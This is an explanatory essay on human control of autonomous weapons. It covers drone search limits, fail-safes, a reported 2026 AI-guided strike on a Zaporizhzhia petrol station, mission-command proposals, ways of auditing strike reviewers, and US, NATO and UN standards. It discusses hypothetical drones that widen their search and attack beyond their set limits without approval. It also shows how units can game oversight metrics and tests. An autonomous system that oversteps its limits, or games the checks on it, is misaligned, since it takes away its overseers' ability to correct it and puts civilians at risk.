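A commander can limit the area in which a weapon operates by programming a boundary, fixing the weapon in place or steering it by remote control. A programmed boundary depends on the weapon's navigation, which jamming can disrupt. To limit operating time, the weapon can switch itself off after a set period, or its users can switch it on only when they need it. A commander can also limit the weapon's effects by restricting the type and number of munitions it carries. The number of munitions caps how many wrong objects it can attack, from one for a drone with a single warhead to twelve for a launcher with twelve missiles.

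Recall and self-deactivation are for when something goes wrong. Recall is an order from a person, so it needs a working link, while self-deactivation works without one. The weapon automatically stops, returns to a set place or destroys itself when it crosses its boundary, runs out of time or malfunctions. A 1907 treaty already required drifting sea mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. Self-deactivation can still be dangerous, since a drone that destroys itself over a village can kill people there. The mechanism can also fail, and a 2 percent failure rate would leave 20 of every 1,000 drones live after they should have shut down.

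A fail-safe can respond only to things the weapon can measure. A drone can check the time or its position, but it has no general way to check whether the commander would still want the attack.

Control over the surroundings means keeping civilians away. Navies can declare a zone closed to civilian ships, and armies can put up fences and warning signs. Armed forces already do this for sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defences. But an attacker can rarely fence off ground that the enemy holds, and people who are warned to leave a town may be unable to.

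Boulanin and colleagues want commanders to combine these measures and to tighten one where another is weak. If the enemy may jam the link, for example, the target profile should be narrower and the fail-safe stricter. They doubt that limits on the weapon alone can be enough in most combat, and think some human supervision is necessary except in the most static and predictable settings. Lawyers still disagree about how far existing law imposes such limits, as SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) noted.

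### How much a smaller search helps

Suppose civilian vehicles appear in a district at a rate of 2 per square kilometre per hour, and the software mistakes 5 percent of them for targets. The number of wrongful attacks to expect is:

expected wrongful attacks = vehicles per sq km per hour × area × hours × share mistaken for targets

A search of 10 square kilometres lasting half an hour would lead to an average of 2 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 wrongful attacks, or about 50 in a hundred such searches. A search of 2 square kilometres lasting six minutes would lead to an average of 2 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.02, or about 2 in a hundred searches. These figures assume that the drones see everything in the area, attack everything they flag and have enough munitions to do so.

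The commander sets two of the four inputs, the area and the time, and so knows them fairly well. Traffic can be estimated by having another drone count vehicles on the road the day before, but the next day may be market day, or residents may flee the district. The share of vehicles that the software mistakes for targets comes from tests, and it can be much higher in unfamiliar conditions.

| Search | Vehicles per sq km per hour | Share mistaken | Expected wrongful attacks |
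|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sq km for 30 minutes | 2 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 2 sq km for 6 minutes | 2 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 2 sq km for 6 minutes, both estimates three times too low | 6 | 15% | 0.18 |
| 2 sq km for 6 minutes, over a busy town | 200 | 5% | 2 |

The third row is the best argument for limits set in advance. Even with both estimates badly wrong, the small search is safer than the large search with correct estimates. A commander can therefore use the inputs they control to compensate for the ones they don't. The last row shows that this doesn't work over a busy town, where even six minutes is far too long.

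The formula counts only vehicles that arrive during the search. One parked civilian vehicle per square kilometre would add 0.1 expected wrongful attacks, five times the original figure, to the short search over the quiet district. Shortening the search further would hardly help, because the drone may see the parked vehicles in its first minute.

If enemy vehicles are spread across the district as evenly as civilian ones, the small search also finds only a twenty-fifth as many enemy vehicles. The unit would have to fly 25 small searches to find as many as the large one does, which would bring the expected number of wrongful attacks back to 0.5. A smaller search reduces wrongful attacks per target destroyed only if the commander has some reason to think that the enemy is in those 2 square kilometres at that time.

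A unit can obey a limit on each search while defeating the limit's purpose, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Suppose a rule limits each search to 2 square kilometres and six minutes. A unit under pressure to find targets can launch 25 drones one after another and record 25 missions that each obeyed the rule. A daily limit on total search area and time would prevent this, but commanders would probably resist it more than a limit on each search.

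### The tanks that scattered

In Just Security's example, a commander sends a swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The example is a good test of these limits. At launch, the commander's decision looks tightly limited, since it covers one formation in one place.

The area the drones would now have to search depends on how fast the tanks moved. A tank moving across country at 10 km an hour travels about 3.3 km in 20 minutes, so if nobody saw which way the tanks went, they could be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square kilometres. If they drove along roads at 30 km an hour, they could be up to 10 km away, and the circle would cover 314 square kilometres. With the traffic and error rate from the first example, a half-hour search would lead to an expected 1.75 wrongful attacks in the smaller circle and nearly 16 in the larger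 one.

The circle where the tanks could be grows in area with the square of the time since they were last seen, so after 40 minutes it is four times as large as after 20. A time limit that starts at takeoff leaves out the time between the last sighting and takeoff. It would be better to measure the limit from the last sighting and have the drones turn back when it runs out.

The order is also hard to turn into a limit, because a drone can't detect which formation a tank belongs to. It can check whether an object looks like a tank, whether the object is within a kilometre of a certain crossroads and whether the time is before 2.30 p.m. These checks approximate the commander's intention well while the formation stays together, but much less well once the tanks have mixed with other units or the area has grown to include farms.

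The drones could search only the original area and then shut down, which would protect civilians but probably waste the mission. They could send back pictures and wait for an operator to select targets again, if the link works. Or they could widen the search by themselves. Just Security points out that if the swarm then broke the law of armed conflict, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. A commander could reduce that uncertainty by stating before launch what the drones should do if the tanks have moved. Scattering is an ordinary response to drones, so it would be careless not to plan for it.

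### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the operators who sent a drone to the Zaporizhzhia petrol station on July 6, 2026 let its software choose the exact aim point, and the software was most likely looking for propane tanks. The drone did not reach the tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

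Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that nobody was flying the drone. The drones in these attacks carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. This one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside such drones. The computer from the July 6 strike was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images it used to navigate. They said they could also see code showing what kinds of object it was trained to attack.

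If that is right, this is better evidence than we have for the V2U, because it covers the target profile as well as the hardware. But all of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Nvidia confirmed the computer's model from reporters' photographs of two other drones that had failed to explode.

News reports called the drone fully autonomous. Under the Pentagon's definitions it could arguably count as semi-autonomous, because operators had selected the station and the software chose only among the things there. The drone's limits were fairly strict. It had one place to go and probably one type of object to look for, and it could explode only once. Under the Russian standard that Salon describes, these limits count as human control.

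The exposure formula would also have rated the attack as very safe, because it counts only errors of recognition and a propane tank at a petrol station is easy to recognise. It leaves out the people near a correctly identified target and what happens when the drone hits a wall on the way.

It also can't determine whether anyone should have chosen the station. Kramer quotes no one who says that the station served the army. Local air-defence officials said that Russia had been testing these drones on pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres. bne IntelliNews' *Russia hits over 200 Ukrainian petrol stations in June-July campaign* reports that Russia had attacked stations in several regions, including Zaporizhzhia, almost daily since spring, also using glide bombs and other drones. The choice of a petrol station therefore looks like policy rather than a programming error.

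A pilot with a video link might have turned away after seeing people, or might have used it to hit the station more accurately. Limits set in advance restrict a weapon to what its users decided, so they protect civilians only if the users meant them to.

### Command instead of control

In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), the researcher Merel Ekelhof objected that discussions of human control focus narrowly on one operator and one weapon. Armed forces control violence through a longer process in which many people set objectives, study targets, choose weapons and write rules for using them. Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* argues that the law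 already requires commanders to learn about the target, the place and the weapon's effects before they attack, so a new standard that asks for the same information adds little.

This is a fair description of how armies work. A pilot who drops a bomb on coordinates from headquarters makes few of the decisions that matter. But it makes it easy to claim human control over almost any attack, since someone will have planned part of it. Boulanin and colleagues accept that control is spread over many people, but they insist that involvement at an earlier stage can't replace measures at the point of use. Planners who decide that a district is worth searching can't judge a van that drives into it the next day.

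In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues go further and propose replacing control with command. They extend mission command, a common practice in Western armies, to machines. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the subordinate, human or machine, to work out how to do the job. They argue that constant supervision needs a communications link the enemy can attack, gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and doesn't match the way armies already assign responsibility.

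Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander hears about it partway through and approves. In their view, the vehicle did what a good human subordinate would have done.

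It probably is, and for an ambulance the decision is easy to defend. The same freedom is harder to defend for the swarm that has lost its tanks. If the drones find a tank 300 metres outside their area and can't reach the commander, they attack because that serves the purpose of the mission. The commander can approve the attack afterwards but can't reverse it. The limit also stopped restraining the drones when the link failed, which is when a limit set in advance matters most. A lieutenant who stretches an order knows why the commander gave it and can face a court martial for a bad decision. Hepworth and colleagues concede that the mutual trust on which mission command relies doesn't extend to machines.

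Command could still work for weapons if some limits were absolute. The software might choose its own route, speed and order of attack, but never extend its area, its time or its list of targets. This is closer to an earlier version of the idea, called advance control directives, which Hepworth and colleagues credit to a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt. Devitt modelled them on the instructions that patients write for a time when they can't speak for themselves. The people who write either kind of directive have trouble imagining the situation in which somebody will have to apply it.

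The Dutch researcher Ilse Verdiesen prefers the term "oversight" to "control". Verdiesen argues that control usually means the ability to cause or prevent an outcome, and that nobody has that ability once an autonomous weapon is in the air. Verdiesen therefore proposes a framework for oversight by institutions as well as operators, before, during and after a weapon's use. The claim that nobody has control after launch is too broad, since Patriot crews can abort a missile in flight. But institutions can find problems that no single commander sees. An inspector who reads a month of records could notice the unit that flew 25 small searches in a row and tighten the rule, though only after the attacks.

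### Old information in ordinary weapons

The most serious objection to all these proposals is that judgments made in advance become outdated. Boulanin and colleagues treat an attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. By that definition, a single attack with the newer Harpy can last nine hours. The law requires users to do everything feasible to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. They can hardly do this if they can't see the target or communicate with the weapon.

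Defenders reply that armies have always fired on old information. A cruise missile that flies 1,000 km at 880 km an hour is in the air for more than an hour, and a family can enter the targeted house in that time. Just Security's *Defining meaningful human control* gives the example of a fighter pilot who has meaningful control over an attack on an enemy aircraft beyond visual range, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and may have only seconds to decide.

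The reply shows that some staleness is tolerable, but not that any amount is. An artillery shell lands within a minute or two, so its crew's information has little time to age. Boulanin and colleagues also see a fundamental difference in how the place of attack is decided. The user of an ordinary weapon chooses the specific target, time and place, even if the choice turns out to be a bad one. Shells fired at the tanks' old position would have hit an empty field, or anyone who had since entered it. A swarm that searches for the tanks carries the attack, based on the same old information, into villages that nobody had considered when the commander approved it.

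But a shell can't check what it is about to hit. Kramer reports that some experts want future weapons to be required to carry AI, because a weapon that can make this check may be safer. That argument is strong for a drone that flies to a place its commander has chosen, attacks if it detects the expected target there, and otherwise shuts down. Its sensors can only prevent an attack, so it should hit the wrong thing less often than an equally accurate shell aimed at the same spot. The argument is much weaker for a drone that may go on to search for something else, because it can then attack people whom the shell would never have reached.

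## How to measure whether supervision works

Approvals, vetoes and limits set before launch are meant to prevent wrong attacks, so the best measure of a supervisor would be how many wrong attacks they prevent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight similarly, by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. But the number of prevented attacks can't be observed directly, because those attacks didn't happen. Approvals, rejections and the seconds spent on each decision are much easier to count, but a unit can improve all three without preventing any wrong attacks.

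### What the logs can show

A recorded approval shows that somebody pressed a button before the weapon fired, and it identifies that person for investigators. It doesn't show whether the person looked at the target, so a unit can get a perfect record on this indicator by approving everything. Baum and Laux point out that one person may form a judgment independently of the software while another in the same position forms it through the software. An operator who studies the raw picture leaves the same log entry as one who sees only a map of labelled targets, even though the second has little chance of noticing that a label is wrong.

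The log is even less useful for assessing a supervisor on the loop, because one who watches carefully and decides not to step in leaves the same record as one who has fallen asleep.

The time spent on each decision limits how much checking an operator could have done. Nobody can phone a nearby unit in two seconds, which is why the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza drew so much attention. But a long decision time is weak evidence of checking, because the operator may have been away from the screen. Averages are also easy to distort. Fifty approvals of two seconds each and one target left open for 50 minutes average about a minute. The median in that case would be two seconds, but a unit that knows inspectors look at the median can leave every target on the screen for 30 seconds without checking it.

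The share of proposals that reviewers reject seems more informative, since a reviewer who never refuses anything may be a rubber stamp. Take again the drone with 67 flags, 49 of them wrong, and the reviewer who catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and refuses 10 percent of the right ones. That reviewer rejects 31 flags, or 47 percent. Someone who rejected 47 percent of the flags at random would have the same rejection rate:

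| Reviewer | Flags rejected | Right strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at each picture | 31 | 16 | 20 |
| Rejects at random | 31 | 10 | 26 |

The appropriate rejection rate depends on how accurate the software is. If 99 percent of its flags are right, a good reviewer rejects very few. A ministry that demanded at least 10 percent rejections would push units to reject valid targets. It would also give the manufacturer a reason to lower the software's threshold for flagging targets, so that people have more false ones to reject. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating. If a unit's rejection rate falls from 40 percent to 5 percent in a week, with the same software and the same kind of terrain, its reviewers have probably stopped checking the flags properly.

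### Planting false targets

Testers can measure the catch rate more directly by slipping cases with known answers into the queue. For example, they might insert a recorded image of a tractor labeled "tank" and have the software block the strike if the reviewer approves it.

Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted false targets. The best estimate of their catch rate is 80 percent, but they may have been lucky or unlucky. A common approximation for the 95 percent range is:

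catch rate ± 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of plants)

This gives 72 to 88 percent, and a slightly more accurate method gives 71 to 87 percent. With 16 caught out of 20, the range is 58 to 92 percent, which is too wide to be much use. Even 100 plants leave a lot of doubt, because among the drone's 49 wrong flags, a catch rate of 87 percent would let through about 6 wrong strikes and a rate of 71 percent would let through about 14.

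The range also assumes that reviewers can't tell plants from real cases. If they recognise a share s of the plants as fakes and catch all of those, their catch rate on the others is:

(measured catch rate − s) ÷ (1 − s)

If reviewers recognise half the planted cases as tests and catch all of those, a measured catch rate of 80 percent means they catch only 60 percent of the rest. Adding more planted cases would narrow the range around the measured rate without correcting this error.

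Reviewers could also catch every planted unlawful target by rejecting everything, so testers need to plant lawful targets too and count how many the reviewers reject.

Airports have long used a version of this test. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's belongings and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the fake images also make threats appear more often, which helps because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. Screeners also find out whether they were right, which often isn't true of people who approve strikes.

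At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88 percent of the projected threats. But when 51 of the airport's screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged 34 percent unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray but 8 percent of those with bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic threat, their catch rate on the rest would be about 82 percent by the formula above. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88 percent probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also do better on a separate certification test.

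Planting fake targets in a war would be harder. An image recorded yesterday may have the wrong weather or shadows. A reviewer who sends a second drone will find an empty field and catch the fake without having to recognise that the image shows a tractor. Each fake also takes time from real decisions, and if a reviewer approves one, a software fault could cause a real strike on whatever is at those coordinates. Testers could avoid some of these risks by planting fakes only in quiet periods, but reviewers would soon learn to expect them then.

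### When units test themselves

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, has undercover testers carry fake weapons and bombs through checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests run by a separate Department of Homeland Security team. One tester set off an alarm, and screeners then missed the fake explosive taped to the tester's back. Two years later, undercover testers still got through more than 70 percent of the time, according to IFSEC Global's *Failure rate of US airport security screenings is higher than 70%* (2017).

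These results aren't directly comparable with the 88 percent figure, which comes from another country and covers only the reading of X-ray images. The undercover testers were trying to get past the whole checkpoint, so their results don't show how well screeners do against an average smuggler. But an enemy who uses decoys is also trying to defeat the system, so an army needs tests like these as well as a routine catch rate.

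It matters who runs the tests. In 2015 the US Transportation Security Administration had a contractor repeat the covert tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. Screeners did worse than the local results had suggested, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's follow-up, *Aviation Security* (2019), drew on more than 15,000 tests. In each of three half-year periods, testers from headquarters recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than testers from the airports did.

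The way officials ran some of the local tests inflated the results, whether or not anyone meant to cheat. At one airport, officials hid the threats in the same bag every time, and screeners had learned to recognise it. At another, the official in charge of the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. The TSA was reporting the local figures to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

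Starting in fiscal year 2018, the TSA judged airport directors partly on how closely their local test results matched those from headquarters. The gap generally narrowed, though for checkpoints it remained larger than the TSA's limit. Because the comparison had also become a target, the gap could have narrowed either because local tests improved or because screeners were warned when the headquarters team was in town.

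The TSA's inspection office has stricter methods. It tells an airport's director about a test only shortly before it begins, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because word of a test spreads. It chooses airports at random, excludes results from screeners who have already seen the same item, and sets the rules for excluding data before testing starts. An outside team could do much the same with strike reviewers by inserting a new kind of false target at several command posts within the same hour. The team would constantly need new cases, because each one becomes much less useful once reviewers have talked about it.

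Sometimes no one reports the results. GAO found that nearly 14 percent of US airports submitted no threat image data in the 2013 fiscal year, although TSA policy required monthly reports. The TSA said this was partly because new X-ray machines couldn't run the software. Units at war would have stronger reasons for not reporting.

### Finding out who was killed

The number of wrongful strikes found afterwards is the only one of these indicators that measures the harm itself, but it depends on how thoroughly investigators look. If a unit makes 20 wrongful strikes, the record shows 10 when investigators find half of them and 2 when they find a tenth. The second record looks five times better, although the unit's judgment is the same. Dismissing investigators can therefore improve the record, and it is cheaper than retraining reviewers. A unit can also lower the count by recording dead civilians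 as fighters, as American units did in Vietnam.

Investigating a random sample of strikes would remove much of this incentive. Suppose inspectors pick 100 of a unit's 1,000 strikes at random and find that 10 hit the wrong thing. The true number among all 1,000 is then probably between about 55 and 175. The inspectors can't choose only the easy cases, and the unit can't lower the estimate by reporting fewer incidents.

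Many strikes are hard to investigate because they happen on ground the enemy holds. Even at Minab, which drew worldwide attention, counts of the dead differ. If a drone burns out a truck on a back road, investigators may never establish who was in it. Suppose inspectors sample 100 strikes and find 10 wrong and 60 right, but can't resolve the other 30. The share of wrong strikes in the sample could then be anywhere from 10 to 40 percent.

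The number of wrongful strikes depends on the software and the surroundings as well as the supervisor. The supervisor of a ship's anti-missile gun can be inattentive and still have a clean record, because almost everything the gun fires at is a missile. Even an excellent reviewer will approve some wrongful strikes over a town. To separate the reviewer's contribution, inspectors would have to check rejected targets too. If reviewers refused 29 wrongly flagged tractors and approved 20, they caught about 60 percent of the errors. Following up refusals takes surveillance time that a commander would rather use to find new targets, but without it an army can't tell whether its reviewers have good judgment or are just lucky.

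### A single score for control

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose combining several aspects of control into one number. They designed it for cyber weapons, but its parts apply to drones as well. Each system gets a score from 0 to 1 on five questions. Do its owners understand how it behaves? Can they predict its targets? Can they override it? How long do they have between seeing an action and its becoming irreversible? Can somebody outside the unit audit the records? The total is:

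control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The pass mark rises with the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. It is 0.875 when that probability is 85 percent and 0.98 when it is 100 percent. Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative, not measured.

A weighted sum lets high scores on some parts make up for a low score on another. The table compares the 0.875 pass mark with separate minimums for each part, which in the model are about 0.93 for override and 0.85 for each of the others.

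| Scores | Total | Passes on the total? | Meets every minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on every part | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| Override 0.60, all others 1 | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Time 0, all others 1 | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| Override 0.50, all others 1 | 0.85 | No | No |

The example with override at 0.60 comes from the paper itself, and it is why the paper requires a check of each part as well as the total. The system in the third row is worse. Its time score of 0 means that an action is irreversible as soon as anyone can see it, so the stop button always works but can never be pressed in time. The system's total still passes by a wide margin.

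Minimums prevent this, but they can be too rigid. An anti-missile gun at sea could never reach 0.85 for time, even though its surroundings make it fairly safe. Nayak and colleagues meet the same problem with defensive cyber systems, which are valuable because they react faster than people. They consider a separate standard for these systems that gives more weight to prediction and audit. Different minimums for a gun at sea and a drone over a town seem unavoidable. Someone other than the weapon's owner should then decide which set applies, since the owner will usually prefer the easier one.

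The scores are also uncertain. Nayak and colleagues gave a hypothetical, well-governed defensive system 0.91, which is a pass. Three separate runs of a language model, using the same criteria, scored it between 0.80 and 0.82, which is a fail. All eleven real cyber operations in the study fell far below the pass mark in both sets of scores. The method therefore seems better at identifying poor control than at certifying good control.

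The total also provides little information about the person on duty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists self-control as a condition for effective oversight, along with the power to affect the outcome and access to the relevant information. An operator who is exhausted or afraid to refuse a commander may lack self-control while the weapon's score stays the same.

### Checklists and "humanwashing"

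Civilian regulators have a similar problem. The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't cover military systems, requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check this. An auditor can use a checklist to verify that the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can count how many errors overseers catch while monitoring the system for a set period.

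Checklists take little effort, but a system can pass one even if its overseers catch no errors. Experiments can measure whether overseers catch errors, but they need specialists, and their results may not carry over to another setting. It is also unclear how often to repeat them. If every software update or change of staff calls for a new experiment, a unit that updates its drones weekly would never finish testing. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. That would be too lenient for weapons, because a missing stop button is a good reason to reject a design that relies on a human veto, but having one is very weak evidence that the veto works.

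Langer and colleagues also warn that some requirements have no clear right answer to test against. This also limits tests that use planted cases. Testers know whether they planted a tractor or a tank, but experienced lawyers may disagree about whether a strike on a real tank would cause excessive harm to people in the house next to it. A test that uses only cases with agreed answers leaves out some of the hardest judgments. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because its owners can argue afterwards that it was the best one possible.

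Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued more broadly in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms assume, without evidence, that people can provide that oversight. Such policies can then make a flawed algorithm look legitimate and help the agency that adopted it avoid accountability. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) builds on this argument. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to describing human involvement in a way that makes a system look as good as possible while leaving out its drawbacks.

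Adding a person to a system is not in itself evidence that the system has improved. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and combinations did better when the AI alone did not outperform the person. Human review of strikes can still be useful, because a reviewer who can only refuse targets cannot add a wrong strike to the machine's list, though they may remove right ones.

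Readers can test a claim of human supervision by asking what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it. The Pentagon's statement that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions answers neither question. That doesn't prove humanwashing, because the Pentagon may have good evidence that it keeps secret. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, so the statement should not reassure them much.

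### Secret results and outside auditors

An army has good reasons to keep some results secret. If it published that its reviewers miss 40 percent of a certain kind of decoy, the enemy would build more of them. Inspector General Roth told Congress that the results of one round of US airport tests were classified as Secret. GAO also left the detection rates out of the public version of its 2019 audit, but it could still explain how the tests worked and why the local ones were unreliable. An army could likewise publish who tests its reviewers, how often and by what method, and show the catch rates only to auditors with security clearance.

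Secrecy can also keep results from the people who need them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes an audit of airport checkpoints in which the Department of Homeland Security classified a key finding as Top Secret and allowed only 13 people to see it. The TSA's leaders, who would have had to fix the problem, were not among them. The department's secretary told lawmakers that the agency had carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general wrote in March 2026 that the office had received no evidence of this.

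Even when the right people get the results, they may not act on them. From 2015, TSA inspectors used a new process to submit nine weaknesses they had found in covert tests so that they could be fixed. By September 2018 the TSA had formally resolved none of them, according to GAO, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

Outside auditors would need some power over operations as well as access to the data. Under EU rules, for example, an airport screener who falls below the minimum catch rate has to retrain and pass a test before screening again. A similar rule for strike reviewers would take people off duty during a war, when commanders can least spare them. Commanders would probably resist the rule unless it had an exception for emergencies, but they could then declare an emergency whenever reviewers failed.

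## What national and international rules require

An army is unlikely to let auditors take its reviewers off duty unless a law or policy requires it. The rules in force today cover attacks in some detail but hardly mention the supervisor. How much to add is now disputed in Washington and at UN talks in Geneva.

### The law on planning an attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, puts three main duties on attackers. They must tell civilians and civilian objects from fighters and military targets (distinction). They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). They must also take precautions, such as doing everything feasible to check the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be civilian. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out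 these duties most fully. The United States, Israel and Turkey never joined it, though many of its rules bind them as customary law.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. The phrase refers to people, but states disagree about what these people must still do once a weapon chooses its own targets.

On one reading, the duties imply human control because somebody has to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage, and nobody can do that for a target they don't know about in a place they can't see. A commander who sends a drone to search a valley for a radar has assessed the valley, but the crew may since have moved the radar next to a clinic.

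On the other reading, the law requires a reasonable decision and leaves open how the attacker identifies the target. Commanders may lawfully fire a homing missile without seeing what it will hit. If the test results are good and the valley is quiet, the commander has met that requirement. Russia goes further in a transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, where its delegate says autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that humanitarian law exists to limit, and sees no convincing case for new restrictions.

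The second reading is probably closer to the treaty's text, but commanders would still face limits on what they can launch. The law already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires, so someone must be able to foresee fairly well what the weapon will do where it is used. That implies human control over the decision to launch, but leaves open how much control is needed afterwards.

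Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that in December 2025 the chair moved human judgement and control from the UN draft's section on existing law to its section on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The placement matters to governments because states that signed up to the earlier version would have been accepting that the law already requires human control.

Article 36 of the protocol also obliges states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It was written for weapons that stay the same after the review. France and the United States both told the September meeting that the experts had not settled when a modified system needs another review. That is a large gap if engineers retrain the software every week.

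### Comparing the wordings

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American, British and NATO standards. The UN wording comes from the expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*.

| Source | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Pentagon policy |
| United Kingdom | "appropriate human oversight"; in a related document, "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Defence ministry policy |
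| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" | Principles agreed by members |
| UN experts, December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Draft |

The nouns "judgment", "oversight" and "control" differ more than the adjectives attached to them. A commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack and have no further involvement. Oversight suggests that someone is still watching, and control suggests that someone can change what happens. NATO's wording calls for judgment without specifying that it be human. It also calls for human responsibility, which an army can assign to an officer who had no influence on the attack.

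A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone out for nine hours with no radio link could meet the American standard by making a careful decision to launch, and NATO's by naming the officer responsible. The British standard is harder to meet because nobody oversees the drone in flight, but a minister could argue that having no oversight is appropriate over open sea. Under the UN draft, the commander would have to claim that limits on the drone's area, time and targets count as control.

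According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN group asked delegates whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. Italy's delegate later described the agreed text as recognising control "directly or indirectly".

None of the four wordings lists a specific weapon as forbidden. All four would rule out weapons used in war without any human decision, but no army is seeking such weapons.

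According to The Cove, the three national and alliance standards rest on the same law and differ mainly in the procedures, training and records they imply. These differences can still matter. In a hypothetical example, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software has recommended, and asks a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australia had published no doctrine that answers the question.

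### The Pentagon's senior review

Directive 3000.09 constrains the military more through the procedure it requires than through the standard it sets. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon must pass a second review before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

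The officials check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment, that there is a plan for testing (and, at the second review, that the tests have gone well), and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input. This last check is the closest the directive comes to a rule for the swarm whose target tanks have scattered, but it helps only if the commander's intentions were clear enough to program.

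The US deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do some supervised defences, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

In practice, the directive forbids fielding certain weapons without particular signatures. This is a real constraint, because an official can be caught breaking it. But the directive bans no category of weapon and doesn't require anyone to approve each target. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim doesn't fit the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

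### An update that has not appeared

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. There seems to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but doesn't require it to tell the public.

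The memorandum gives little indication of what should change. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a person on the loop could meet that definition. The memorandum mentions human oversight only to criticize America's competitors for neglecting it. It also provides for a classified annex, which may be more specific.

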